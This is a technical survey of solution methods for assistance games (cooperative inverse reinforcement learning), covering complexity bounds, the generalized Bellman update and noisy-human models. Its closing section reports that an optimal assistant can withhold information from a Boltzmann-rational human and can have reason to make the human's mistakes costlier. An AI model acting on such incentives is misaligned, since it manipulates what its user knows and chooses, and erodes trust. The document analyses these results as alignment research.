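# Approximate solvers for assistance games: methods, scale and loss of optimality

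## Assistance games, and why solving them exactly is expensive

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work on one task and share one reward, when only the person knows what earns that reward. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want and must infer the rest from the person's actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what its user wants when the user cannot write that down in full. Many papers still call the game by that title or its abbreviation, CIRL. Fern and colleagues had described a similar model in 2014, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, which treats the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game the person is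 also a player, and may choose an action partly to teach the assistant something.

The drawback is that a good policy for the assistant is hard to compute. An assistant that does not know the goal has to plan for everything it might later come to believe about the goal, and the number of such plans becomes enormous. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) ran a standard exact algorithm on a small cooking game, and it failed once the human could want any of four recipes. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals. Games of that size require approximate solvers, which differ in the size of game they can handle, what they assume about the human, and how far their policies fall short of the best possible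 one.

### The game, and a kitchen to play it in

Formally, an assistance game consists of:

- a set S of world states, which both players see;
- a set of human actions $A^H$ and a set of assistant actions $A^R$ (the R stands for "robot", the older papers' word for the assistant);
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for the next state;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, or goals, of which the human sees the true one, θ, and the assistant does not;
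- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players share;
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over the starting state and the goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t rounds away count for γ^t of its face value.

Chance picks the starting state and the goal from the prior, and the goal then stays put for the whole game. In every round the players see the state, choose their actions, collect the reward and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what a player has seen so far, and a pair of policies has the value

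$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the goals that the prior allows.

Later papers change details such as the order of moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first in each round and the assistant sees that move before it answers, which gives the assistant one more piece of evidence than when both move at once.

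The cooking game of Malik and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It has m recipes and n ingredients. The state is a list of n numbers, the amount of each ingredient prepared so far. In each round, each player prepares one unit of one ingredient or waits, so each has n + 1 actions. The goal θ is the recipe the human wants, and both players earn 1 if they prepare it and 0 otherwise. The assistant starts with equal belief in all m recipes. The human cannot tell the assistant θ directly, which models the difficulty people have in specifying what they want.

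Malik and colleagues use a version with three ingredients and two recipes for illustration. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. If the pair has two rounds, they have four moves between them. Ignoring discounting, soup needs all four moves, and a sandwich needs three, with one of the pair waiting once. A human on her own has only two moves and can finish neither dish.

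### Planning when the goal is hidden

Suppose first that the human follows a fixed policy, in which the probability of each action depends on the state and her goal but not on the assistant's beliefs. The assistant can then treat her actions as random events in its environment, so it faces a single-agent planning problem.

The simplest model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent sees the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, and after each action the agent receives an observation that gives some information about it. In the kitchen example, the state consists of the list of ingredients and the recipe the human wants. The recipe is hidden, and the observation is the human's latest action.

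An agent in a POMDP keeps a belief b, a probability for every state it might be in, and revises it by Bayes' rule. For an assistant that watches a human with policy $\pi_H$, the revision after the action $a^H$ is

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

Malik and colleagues describe a human who cooks as if she were alone. If she wants soup, she starts with bread, meat or tomatoes, each with probability 1/3. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread or meat, each with probability 1/2. Suppose an assistant initially considers the two dishes equally likely. If she starts with bread, it should lower its probability of soup to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2), or 0.4. If she starts with tomatoes, it should raise that probability to 1.

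What the agent chooses in a POMDP is a conditional plan, σ = (a, v): an action a for now and a map v that assigns a further plan to each observation that may follow. Take a more orderly human, who opens with tomatoes when she wants soup and with bread when she wants a sandwich, and makes bread in the second round either way. Here are three plans for the assistant, all of which begin with meat:

1. Make tomatoes next if the human made tomatoes, and otherwise wait.
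2. Make tomatoes next, whatever the human did.
3. Wait next, whatever the human did.

Plan 1 completes both dishes. Plan 2 completes the soup and spoils the sandwich, and plan 3 does the reverse. Written as (value if soup, value if sandwich), their results are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Such a list, with one value for each state, is the plan's α-vector. Its use is that the value of a plan at any belief is a weighted average of the entries:

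$$V_\sigma(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, \alpha_\sigma(s).$$

With a belief of 0.4 in soup, the three plans are worth 1, 0.4 and 0.6.

The α-vector depends on the human as well as on the plan. Suppose the human always adds bread first, whichever dish she wants, and then adds something that is still missing. Under plan 1, the assistant waits every time, so the soup never gets its second unit of tomatoes and the plan's α-vector falls from (1, 1) to (0, 1).

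The Bellman update computes these vectors backwards from the end of the game. If the vectors for all shorter plans are ready, then

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{z} P(s', z \mid s, a)\, \alpha_{v(z)}(s').$$

The value of following σ from state s is the reward there plus the discounted value of the shorter plan v(z) that the agent follows after observing z, averaged over the possible outcomes. In this formula, s includes the hidden goal. Value iteration, an algorithm from 1971, starts in the last round, builds all the plans that begin one round earlier, discards those that are not best at any belief, and repeats until it reaches the first round. It then picks the plan with the highest value at the starting belief.

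The expense lies in the number of plans. A plan for k rounds consists of one action and one (k − 1)-round plan for each possible observation, so if A is the set of actions and Z the set of observations, the count before any discarding is

$$N_k = |A| \cdot N_{k-1}^{\,|Z|}.$$

The assistant in the three-ingredient kitchen has four actions and four possible observations, so it has 4 possible plans for one round, 1,024 for two and about 4.4 trillion for three. These counts are for the easier problem, in which the human's behavior is already fixed.

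### Two different problems called "solving"

Papers on assistance games use the word "solve" for two computations, and a claim that some method solves large games can mean either.

One problem is to find the joint optimum, the highest value of $J$ that any pair of policies can reach, and a pair that reaches it. The algorithm chooses both the human's policy and the assistant's. The other problem is to find the best response to a fixed human policy, meaning the assistant policy with the highest value when paired with that policy. The preceding paragraphs describe this second problem, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP.

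Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the joint optimum but warn that finding the optimal pair is "not the same as 'solving'" the game. The optimal pair is the best the two players could do if they could agree on everything before the human learns θ. Real users have made no such agreement, and nobody can program them to behave as if they had.

In the kitchen example, the human and the assistant can each follow an optimal policy and still fail to make the right dish, because their policies come from different optimal pairs. In one optimal pair, the assistant starts with meat, and the human starts with bread if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. In another, the assistant also starts with meat, but the human starts with bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. Both pairs always make the right dish. But if the human from the second pair works with the assistant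 from the first and wants a sandwich, she makes bread, the assistant infers that she wants soup and prepares tomatoes, and they fail to make the sandwich.

A best response avoids this problem because it fits the assistant to a specified model of the human, but the result is only as good as that model. It also inherits any flaws in the human's habits. If the human always starts with bread, the assistant learns nothing in the first round, and no sequence of two assistant moves works for both recipes. The best response therefore completes the right dish half the time, while the joint optimum in the same kitchen always completes it.

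Papers differ on what the human's policy can depend on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, and the human's depends only on those and the goal. Lazarski and Fisac also write the human's policy as a function of state, belief and goal. Laidlaw and colleagues use only state and goal, citing the 2016 paper for the claim that an optimal human policy of this kind exists, but the 2016 result as stated does not establish that. Access to the belief lets the human stop signalling once the assistant has understood. Without it, the human can do so only if the state records what the assistant has learned. Dropping the belief is harmless when computing a best response to a given human model, but it excludes human policies that depend on the belief.

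### How to measure what a solver loses

Lazarski and Fisac compute two reference values that make good yardsticks. The oracle value $V^O$ is what the pair would earn if the assistant knew the goal too. The game then has no hidden part and becomes an ordinary MDP in which one planner moves both players. The other value is what the human earns working alone. Between the two lie the quantities that the solvers are after:

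$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'_R} J(\pi_H, \pi'_R) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'_H,\, \pi'_R} J(\pi'_H, \pi'_R) \;\le\; V^O.$$

From left to right, these are the value of the policy that a solver returned for a particular human, the value of the best response to that human, the joint optimum, and the oracle value. Only the first gap is due to the solver. The second arises because the human does not teach as well as she could. The third comes from not knowing the goal, and no algorithm can remove it.

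The third gap is zero in the two-round kitchen, where both values are 1, but it can also be large. Suppose one recipe needs two units of meat, the other needs two units of tomatoes, and the pair has a single round in which both move at once. An assistant that knew the recipe would always succeed, but one that does not know it must guess, so the joint optimum is 1/2.

In experiments, the oracle's reward is often the easiest upper bound to compute, because it requires no reasoning about beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure regret as the difference between the reward the assistant would collect if it knew θ and the reward it does collect. This difference combines all three gaps, so a large regret does not by itself show that a planner is poor.

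The bottom of the scale is the value the human achieves alone. If the assistant can wait without getting in the way, its best response is at least as good as no help, but a badly computed policy can do worse, for example by putting unwanted tomatoes in a sandwich. Laidlaw and colleagues include a "human alone" row in their results for this comparison.

### One planner for two players

The joint optimum looks much harder to find than a best response, because the human's and assistant's policies depend on each other. The assistant needs to know the human's policy to interpret her actions, and she needs to know how it will interpret them to choose a good policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this circularity by having a single imaginary planner choose both policies.

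They take the device from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, which studies control systems in which several controllers see different things. The paper introduces an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the controllers know in common. Because the coordinator cannot see anybody's private information, it gives each controller a prescription, a table listing the action to take for each thing the controller might privately know. This turns the problem of several controllers into one with a single decision-maker, whose actions are prescriptions.

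In an assistance game everything is common knowledge except θ. The assistant has no private information, so its prescription is just an action. The human's is a decision rule, δ, with an action for every possible goal. The game thus turns into a POMDP with the following parts:

- the state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| of them;
- an action is a pair (δ, $a^R$) of a decision rule and an assistant action;
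- the observation is the action the human then takes.

In each round, the coordinator announces a decision rule, such as "tomatoes if soup, wait if sandwich", and an assistant action, such as meat. The human takes the action that the rule gives for her goal. The coordinator sees this action and rules out every goal for which the rule prescribed a different one. If she makes tomatoes, only soup remains. If the rule had been "bread if soup, bread if sandwich", her action would have left the belief at even odds. The coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the assistant's, so an optimal pair needs to keep track of only this belief and the visible state.

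The table must specify what the human would do under goals she does not have, because those rows determine what her action indicates about her actual goal. Choosing bread is evidence that she wants a sandwich only if she would have done something else if she wanted soup.

The price of the construction is the number of tables. There are $|A^H|$ choices for each of |Θ| rows, and any assistant action can go with any table, so the planner chooses among

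$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

actions. With two ingredients each player has three actions. Two recipes then give 3² × 3 = 27 joint actions, three recipes give 3³ × 3 = 81, and six give 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187. The table below sets these counts beside the number of two-round plans, which follows from the earlier formula with three observations, and beside the running times that Malik and colleagues measured for exact value iteration on the two-ingredient game.

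| Recipes | Joint actions | Two-round plans, before discarding | Exact value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 531,441 | 4.4 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | about 43 million | 395 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | about 3.5 billion | out of memory |
| 5 | 729 | about 282 billion | out of memory |
| 6 | 2,187 | about 23 trillion | out of memory |

On a machine with 16 GB of memory, going from two recipes to three increased the running time by a factor of 89, close to the 81-fold increase in the number of two-round plans. Adding an ingredient slowed the algorithm more than adding a recipe did, and with three ingredients it did not finish within two hours. This is probably because a new ingredient gives each player another action and also adds an observation, which raises the exponent in the counting formula. Even with two recipes, three ingredients allow 64 joint actions and about a billion two-round plans.

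In their main text, Malik and colleagues describe exact POMDP algorithms as exponential in the size of the action space, but the proof in their appendix treats one step of value iteration as linear in that size. The formula for $N_k$ supports the appendix on the single step, because doubling the number of actions doubles the number of new plans when the shorter plans are already given. Over several rounds the growth compounds. In the two-ingredient kitchen, the number of two-round plans is the fourth power of the number of actions, and the number of three-round plans is the thirteenth. The factor $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ makes the construction unusable beyond toy sizes. Malik and colleagues' update removes this factor, leaving the planner with only $|A^R|$ actions to consider.

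### What the general complexity results imply

Papers on assistance games often cite theorems about wider classes of problems to support the claim that solving these games exactly is intractable. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues cite two results on POMDPs to explain why planning under uncertainty about the reward is considered intractable. The theorems are correct, but some apply to assistance games less directly than the citations suggest.

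The complexity results all concern a yes-or-no question: given a model and a number K, is there a policy with an expected reward of at least K? The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in time polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE contains those it can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains those that a machine could answer in exponential time if it guessed correctly whenever it had a choice of steps. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

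Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving ordinary MDPs is P-complete and that solving MDPs with partly hidden states (POMDPs) is PSPACE-complete when the number of rounds is finite. PSPACE-complete problems are even less likely than NP-complete problems to have a polynomial-time algorithm, so a fast general-purpose POMDP solver that would handle assistance games is unlikely to exist. This does not prove that assistance games are themselves PSPACE-hard, because they produce a special class of POMDPs that may be easier than the worst case. In these POMDPs, the hidden part of the state never changes, the rest is fully visible, and in the joint problem the human can choose actions that reveal the hidden part.

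With no limit on the number of rounds, the question becomes undecidable for POMDPs, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed this in 1999, with a journal version in 2003. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* describes the result as covering all the main criteria of rational choice. It matters rather little for assistance games, because it concerns exact answers. When γ is below 1, rewards in the distant future hardly count, so one can cut the game off and bound the error. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first 149 rounds add up to less than 0.01.

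Finding the joint optimum of a game with finitely many states, actions and goals is decidable. A decision rule can only rule out goals, so from a given state and prior the coordinator can reach at most one belief for each non-empty subset of Θ, or 63 beliefs for six recipes, and a planning problem with finitely many visible situations is decidable. Value iteration with α-vectors does not benefit from this limit, because it prepares plans for every possible belief, including unreachable ones. The argument fails if the human makes random mistakes, since the belief can then take infinitely many values.

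An assistance game is formally a two-agent Dec-POMDP, a POMDP in which several cooperating agents each receive their own observations. The strongest hardness result is for Dec-POMDPs. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete, even when there are fewer rounds than states. NEXP is proven to be larger than P, so the absence of a polynomial-time algorithm does not rest on a conjecture. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

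Their proof also shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a problem known to be NEXP-complete, which is to decide whether square tiles of given types can cover an n × n grid so that all neighbours match. In the game, two grid positions are drawn at random and one is revealed to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its position without knowing the other's, and the agents lose a point if their two answers could not belong to one correct tiling. To avoid losing a point on any pair of positions, their policies must encode a complete correct tiling. On a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, the agents answer after only 40 rounds, but each policy has to contain more than a million tiles.

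The construction requires both agents to have private information that grows as the game goes on. In an assistance game, only the human has private information, and it is drawn once, before the first move. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's prescriptions must cover every sequence of private observations that an agent may have had. With one yes-or-no observation per round, that is 1,024 sequences per agent after ten rounds and about a million after twenty. In an assistance game with six recipes, the human's table has six rows in every round, and the assistant needs no table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reduction exponentially easier than the general problem in this sense, but they add that the reduced problem may still be very hard because it has many actions.

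Restrictions other than one-sided information can also make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) classifies decentralized problems by their structure. If the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other sees, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the only restriction is that the agents have goal states to reach, it remains NEXP-complete. The paper also cites an older result that even a simple decision problem for two agents is NP-hard when one has at least two actions and the other has at least three.

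There is a similar result for assistance games themselves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the human acts once, the assistant responds once, and the pair then starts again with a new goal. With N goals, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, there are $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ possible pairs of policies. Even without a future to plan for, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the joint optimum, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

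## The generalized Bellman update

Malik and colleagues noticed that the coordinator does not need to search through every decision rule for the human. The human sees the whole state, including the goal, so once the assistant's plan is fixed, she can work out the expected return of each of her actions. A planner can therefore compute her best action directly.

### From a fixed human to one who answers the plan

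When the human follows a fixed policy, the assistant can treat her as part of its environment and use an ordinary POMDP algorithm. This doesn't work when the human thinks ahead. In the kitchen, whether she should start with bread depends on what the assistant will do when it sees bread. Her behavior therefore depends on the assistant's plan, but calculating that plan's value requires knowing her behavior.

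Value iteration offers a way out because it runs backwards. By the time it evaluates a plan σ = ($a^R$, v), it has already computed an α-vector for every shorter plan v($a^H$) that could follow. The entry of that vector at state s′ is what the pair will earn from s′ onwards. The human knows which state she is in, so she can look up the right entries and average them over the possible next states. This gives her Q-value for each action, the expected reward that follows if she takes it:

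$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

The assistant cannot do the same, because it does not know the goal and must average over its belief. A rational human picks the action with the highest Q-value, and substituting that choice into the Bellman update gives

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

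The generalized update replaces the ordinary update's average over observations with a maximum over the human's actions, and is otherwise the same. The formula assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward also depends on the actions, its term moves inside the maximum. The plan v branches only on the human's action. This is enough in the kitchen example because the human's and the assistant's moves determine the next state. If the world also changes at random, the assistant sees the outcome, so its plan needs a branch for each possible outcome.

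The planner thus settles the assistant's plan first and lets the human respond to it. Because both players earn the same reward, it doesn't matter who commits first, as it would between rivals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that in such games the best equilibrium is also the best result either player can get by committing first. The human must still know the plan, because her Q-values depend on how the assistant would react to actions she has not taken.

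### Why nothing is lost

According to the paper's Theorem 1, value iteration with the new update computes an optimal policy for any assistance game. "Optimal" means jointly optimal, so the theorem assumes a rational human who knows the plan. In a one-paragraph proof, Malik and colleagues argue that the human can compute her Q-values because she knows θ, that the maximum always selects her best action, and that the update therefore never prunes that action.

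A line of algebra fills in the argument. Fix a plan σ, a visible state x and a belief b. The coordinator would look for the decision rule δ with the highest expected Q-value, and

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_H\big((x,\theta), \delta(\theta), \sigma\big) \;=\; \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \max_{a^H} Q_H\big((x,\theta), a^H, \sigma\big).$$

The left side compares whole tables, while the right side fills in each row separately. The two are equal because each recipe's row affects only that recipe's term. With six recipes and three human actions, the left side involves comparing 729 tables and the right side 18 Q-values.

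The best row also does not depend on b. If the human wants soup and the assistant's plan is fixed, her best action is the same whether the assistant thinks soup is likely or unlikely. Each plan therefore needs only one α-vector for all beliefs, and every entry in it is at least as high as the corresponding entry for the same plan with a different table. The same argument applies to each round, working back from the last to the first, because higher values in later rounds cannot lower the maximum in earlier ones.

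The generalized Bellman update depends on the human seeing the full state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the human, like the assistant, sees only part of it. In those games she cannot tell which entry of the vector applies to her, so the update does not work without changes.

### One backup by hand

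Suppose the human wants dish 1 or dish 2 with equal probability. In the first round, she gives one of two signals while the assistant waits. In the second, the assistant serves a dish, and both players earn 1 if it is the one she wants. There is no discounting.

The update works backwards from the last round, where the assistant has two plans, serving dish 1 or serving dish 2. Each plan has a vector of the form (value if she wants dish 1, value if she wants dish 2), which is (1, 0) for serving dish 1 and (0, 1) for serving dish 2. A plan for the whole game assigns one of these two plans to each signal, which makes four plans.

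| After signal 1 / after signal 2 | Q-values of the two signals if she wants dish 1 | Q-values if she wants dish 2 | α-vector | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dish 1 / dish 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| dish 2 / dish 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| dish 1 / dish 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| dish 2 / dish 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

For each goal, the α-vector's entry is the larger of the two Q-values. In the first row, a human who wants dish 1 gets 1 by giving signal 1 and 0 by giving signal 2, so the entry for dish 1 is 1. The same holds for dish 2 with the signals reversed, so the plan is worth 1.

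The standard update would combine each of the four plans with each of the four decision rules and compute 16 vectors. For the plan in the first row, the four vectors are (1, 1) if she signals the dish she wants, (1, 0) if she always gives signal 1, (0, 1) if she always gives signal 2, and (0, 0) if she always signals the wrong dish. The new update computes only (1, 1) for this plan.

The first two plans tie, so the human has to know which of them value iteration returned.

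### What the update saves

By Theorem 2, the update reduces the time and memory needed for one step of value iteration by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The proof counts actions, since the time for one step is proportional to their number. The coordinator had $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$ actions, and the planner now has $|A^R|$.

Malik and colleagues timed both versions on the kitchen game with two ingredients.

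| Recipes | Standard update | Generalized update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.158 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 seconds |

The new version was about 63 times faster with two recipes and about 3,550 times faster with three. Theorem 2 gives factors of 9 and 27 for these games, but it covers a single step and takes the shorter plans as given. The saving compounds over several rounds because each round builds on fewer plans. Before any are discarded, the new method has 81 two-round plans in both games, while the standard one has 531,441 and about 43 million respectively. The measured speedups are smaller than these reductions in plan count, probably because both programs discard many plans as they run and because fixed overheads account for much of a 0.07-second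 run.

The number of recipes no longer affects the number of plans, but it still determines the length of the α-vectors, which have one entry for every combination of visible state and recipe. Going from two recipes to six made the new method about four times slower.

Adding a third ingredient makes the game harder for both methods, but the new method took five seconds on a game that the standard one had not finished after two hours. The baseline in these tests is plain value iteration, which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) call a straightforward approach in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*. The ratios measure how much the update improves that algorithm, and a more refined exact solver might have narrowed the gap.

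### A second domain: collecting rocks on Mars

In an appendix, Malik and colleagues repeat the comparison on an adaptation of RockSample, a standard POMDP test problem. A rover on Mars collects rock samples. A scientist steers it during working hours, and it drives itself the rest of the day. Only the scientist knows how valuable each type of rock is, and she cannot tell the rover directly.

The test used a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks. The rover's 25 possible positions and a yes-or-no record for each rock give 400 visible states. The players take turns driving, first the rover for up to $l_R$ steps and then the scientist for exactly $l_H$ steps, and all the steps in a turn count as one action. If $l_R$ and $l_H$ are both 1, the scientist has four actions and the rover has five, since it may also wait. Raising $l_R$ to 2 gives the rover 13. With $l_H$ still 1 and only four possible sets of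 rock values, the coordinator would then have 4⁴ × 13 = 3,328 joint actions.

In this experiment, Malik and colleagues ran only a tree-search planner, not exact value iteration. The planner samples possible futures instead of enumerating all plans. When $l_R$ was above 1, the standard planner and a variant designed for teams of agents both used up 16 GB of memory almost immediately. With the new update, the planner solved the game with $l_R = l_H = 2$ within two hours.

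Malik and colleagues call the result the optimal policy, but their method cannot certify that it is optimal, because their convergence theorem for tree search holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity. In a user study in the same paper, they kept the games short because only tree search could handle longer ones, and they did not want to rely on solutions that might not be optimal. The RockSample experiment shows that the update helps in a game quite unlike cooking, but it does not add to the evidence on exact solutions.

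### What remains exponential

The update takes the number of goals out of the exponent, but the human's actions are still in it. If Γ is the set of continuation plans kept from the previous step, a planner that extends them by one round has

$$|A^R| \times |\Gamma|^{|A^H|}$$

plans to evaluate. This is the general count for POMDPs, with the human's actions as the observations.

For the kitchen with two ingredients, the number of plans before discarding is 3 for one round, 81 for two, about 1.6 million for three and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for four. These counts are the same as for an assistant facing a human with a fixed policy, so finding the joint optimum now requires considering no more plans than finding a best response.

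Pineau and colleagues give two reasons why POMDPs are hard to solve. The "curse of dimensionality" comes from the number of states, and the "curse of history" comes from the number of different sequences of actions and observations that a plan must cover. The generalized Bellman update removes neither. Because part of the state is visible, a 2010 method by Ong and colleagues can ease the curse of dimensionality by representing beliefs in fewer dimensions. Malik and colleagues note that this method is compatible with their update. To address the curse of history, they adapt two approximate planners, one that evaluates plans only at selected beliefs and the tree search used for RockSample.

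The one-round game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues has $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ pairs of policies. The update would remove the first factor and leave the second. Their hardness result implies that no efficient exact algorithm can avoid the second factor in general, unless the conjecture behind the result is false.

### Humans who make mistakes

The maximum in the update assumes that the human never errs. Malik and colleagues relax this by replacing it with an average over what she might do:

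$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(s, \cdot, \sigma)\big)\; Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma).$$

Here $\pi_H$ can be any rule that turns Q-values into probabilities of actions. The human still anticipates the assistant, since its reactions are part of her Q-values, and she also allows for the mistakes she will make later. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational human:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid Q_H) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)\big).$$

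At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

In the two-dish game with β = 2, the plan that serves dish 1 after signal 1 and dish 2 after signal 2 gives the right signal a Q-value of 1 and the wrong one 0. She therefore gives the right signal with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. The plan's α-vector falls from (1, 1) to (0.88, 0.88), so the plan is worth 0.88, which is still better than the 0.5 from plans that ignore her signal.

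In a simulation with three ingredients and four recipes, planning for human mistakes made little difference. When the human was Boltzmann-rational and anticipated the assistant, an assistant that planned for a noisy human made the right dish 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 96.1 per cent for one that wrongly assumed the human was rational.

Fisac and colleagues had already published a solver for Boltzmann-rational humans in 2017, which works on a grid of beliefs. Malik and colleagues list guaranteed optimality, which the grid lacks, among the advantages of their exact method. They say that the noisy version takes no more time or memory than the original and finds an optimal policy for the assistant even when the human is suboptimal. They do not prove that the policy is optimal, because Theorem 1 is stated for the update with the maximum and its proof relies on that maximum.

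### Discarding plans when the human is noisy

The gap matters because of pruning. After each round, value iteration prunes its set of plans, Γ, normally by keeping only those that are best at some belief. Without this step, Γ quickly becomes too large to manage. Malik and colleagues' pseudocode for the general version, which covers noisy humans, includes the same step. The new calculations below show that pruning can remove the best plan when the human is Boltzmann-rational.

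Pruning is safe when the human is rational. Suppose a plan continues with a poor sub-plan after signal 2, and the planner swaps in one that is better at the belief the assistant would then hold. If the human keeps signalling as before, the pair earns at least as much reward. If she changes her signals, she does so only because the pair then earns more.

A Boltzmann-rational human may respond to the improvement by making more mistakes. Suppose β = 5 and she chooses between an action worth 1 and an alternative worth 0. She picks the alternative 0.7 per cent of the time and gets 0.993 on average. If the alternative improves to 0.5, each mistake loses half as much, but she makes it 7.6 per cent of the time, and her average drops to 0.962.

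To see how this affects pruning, add a third dish to the two-dish game. Dish 3 is worth 0.5 to a human who wants dish 1 and 1 to a human who wants dish 2. The continuation vectors are now (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1). Dish 3 is never worse than dish 2 and sometimes better, so pruning discards dish 2. Compare two plans at β = 5, both of which serve dish 1 after signal 1:

- Serving dish 2 after signal 2 has the vector (0.993, 0.993) and is worth 0.993.
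- Serving dish 3 after signal 2 has the vector (0.962, 0.993) and is worth 0.978.

The better plan uses the discarded dish. After pruning, the algorithm can no longer find it, and the best it can return is 0.978.

The general condition follows from the derivative of the Boltzmann average. If $q_i$ is the value of option i, $p_i$ its probability and B the average value, then

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial q_i} = p_i \big(1 + \beta\,(q_i - B)\big).$$

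Improving an option therefore lowers the average whenever that option's value is more than 1/β below the average. At β = 5 the threshold is 0.2. If one option is worth 1 and the other's value increases from 0, the average falls to a minimum of 0.944 when the second option is worth about 0.74, then rises to 1.

A Boltzmann choice between two options falls short of the better one by at most about 0.28/β on average, or 0.056 at β = 5. Pruning loses at most this much in a game with one round of two signals, though losses can add up over a longer game. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) bounds the same distance, between the Boltzmann average and the maximum, for reinforcement learning in general. The problem is therefore minor when the human is nearly rational and becomes more serious as the human makes more errors.

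The algorithm fails at its stated aim of finding the plan with the highest value at the starting belief, because it prunes the better plan, which serves dish 2 after signal 2. It is debatable, though, whether an assistant should follow that plan. Once the human has given signal 2, serving dish 3 is at least as good whatever she wants, so an assistant that reconsiders after each signal would serve dish 3. A human who foresees this would signal less carefully. The plan with dish 2 is therefore better only if the assistant commits to it in advance and she believes the commitment.

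Emmons and colleagues prove a related result, that for every β above 0 there is a game in which the best assistant withholds information from a Boltzmann-rational human, even though neither player has private information. In their example, a human chooses between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The assistant can show her a manual, which reveals the exact values, or a summary, which reveals only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. At β = 1 she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because with the manual she errs more often when the better setting is worth only 1.

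Both effects arise because a Boltzmann-rational human makes fewer mistakes when each mistake loses more reward. An assistant that plans using this model therefore has a reason to make her mistakes worse. If real users do not become more careful as the stakes rise, serving dish 2 only makes their mistakes worse.

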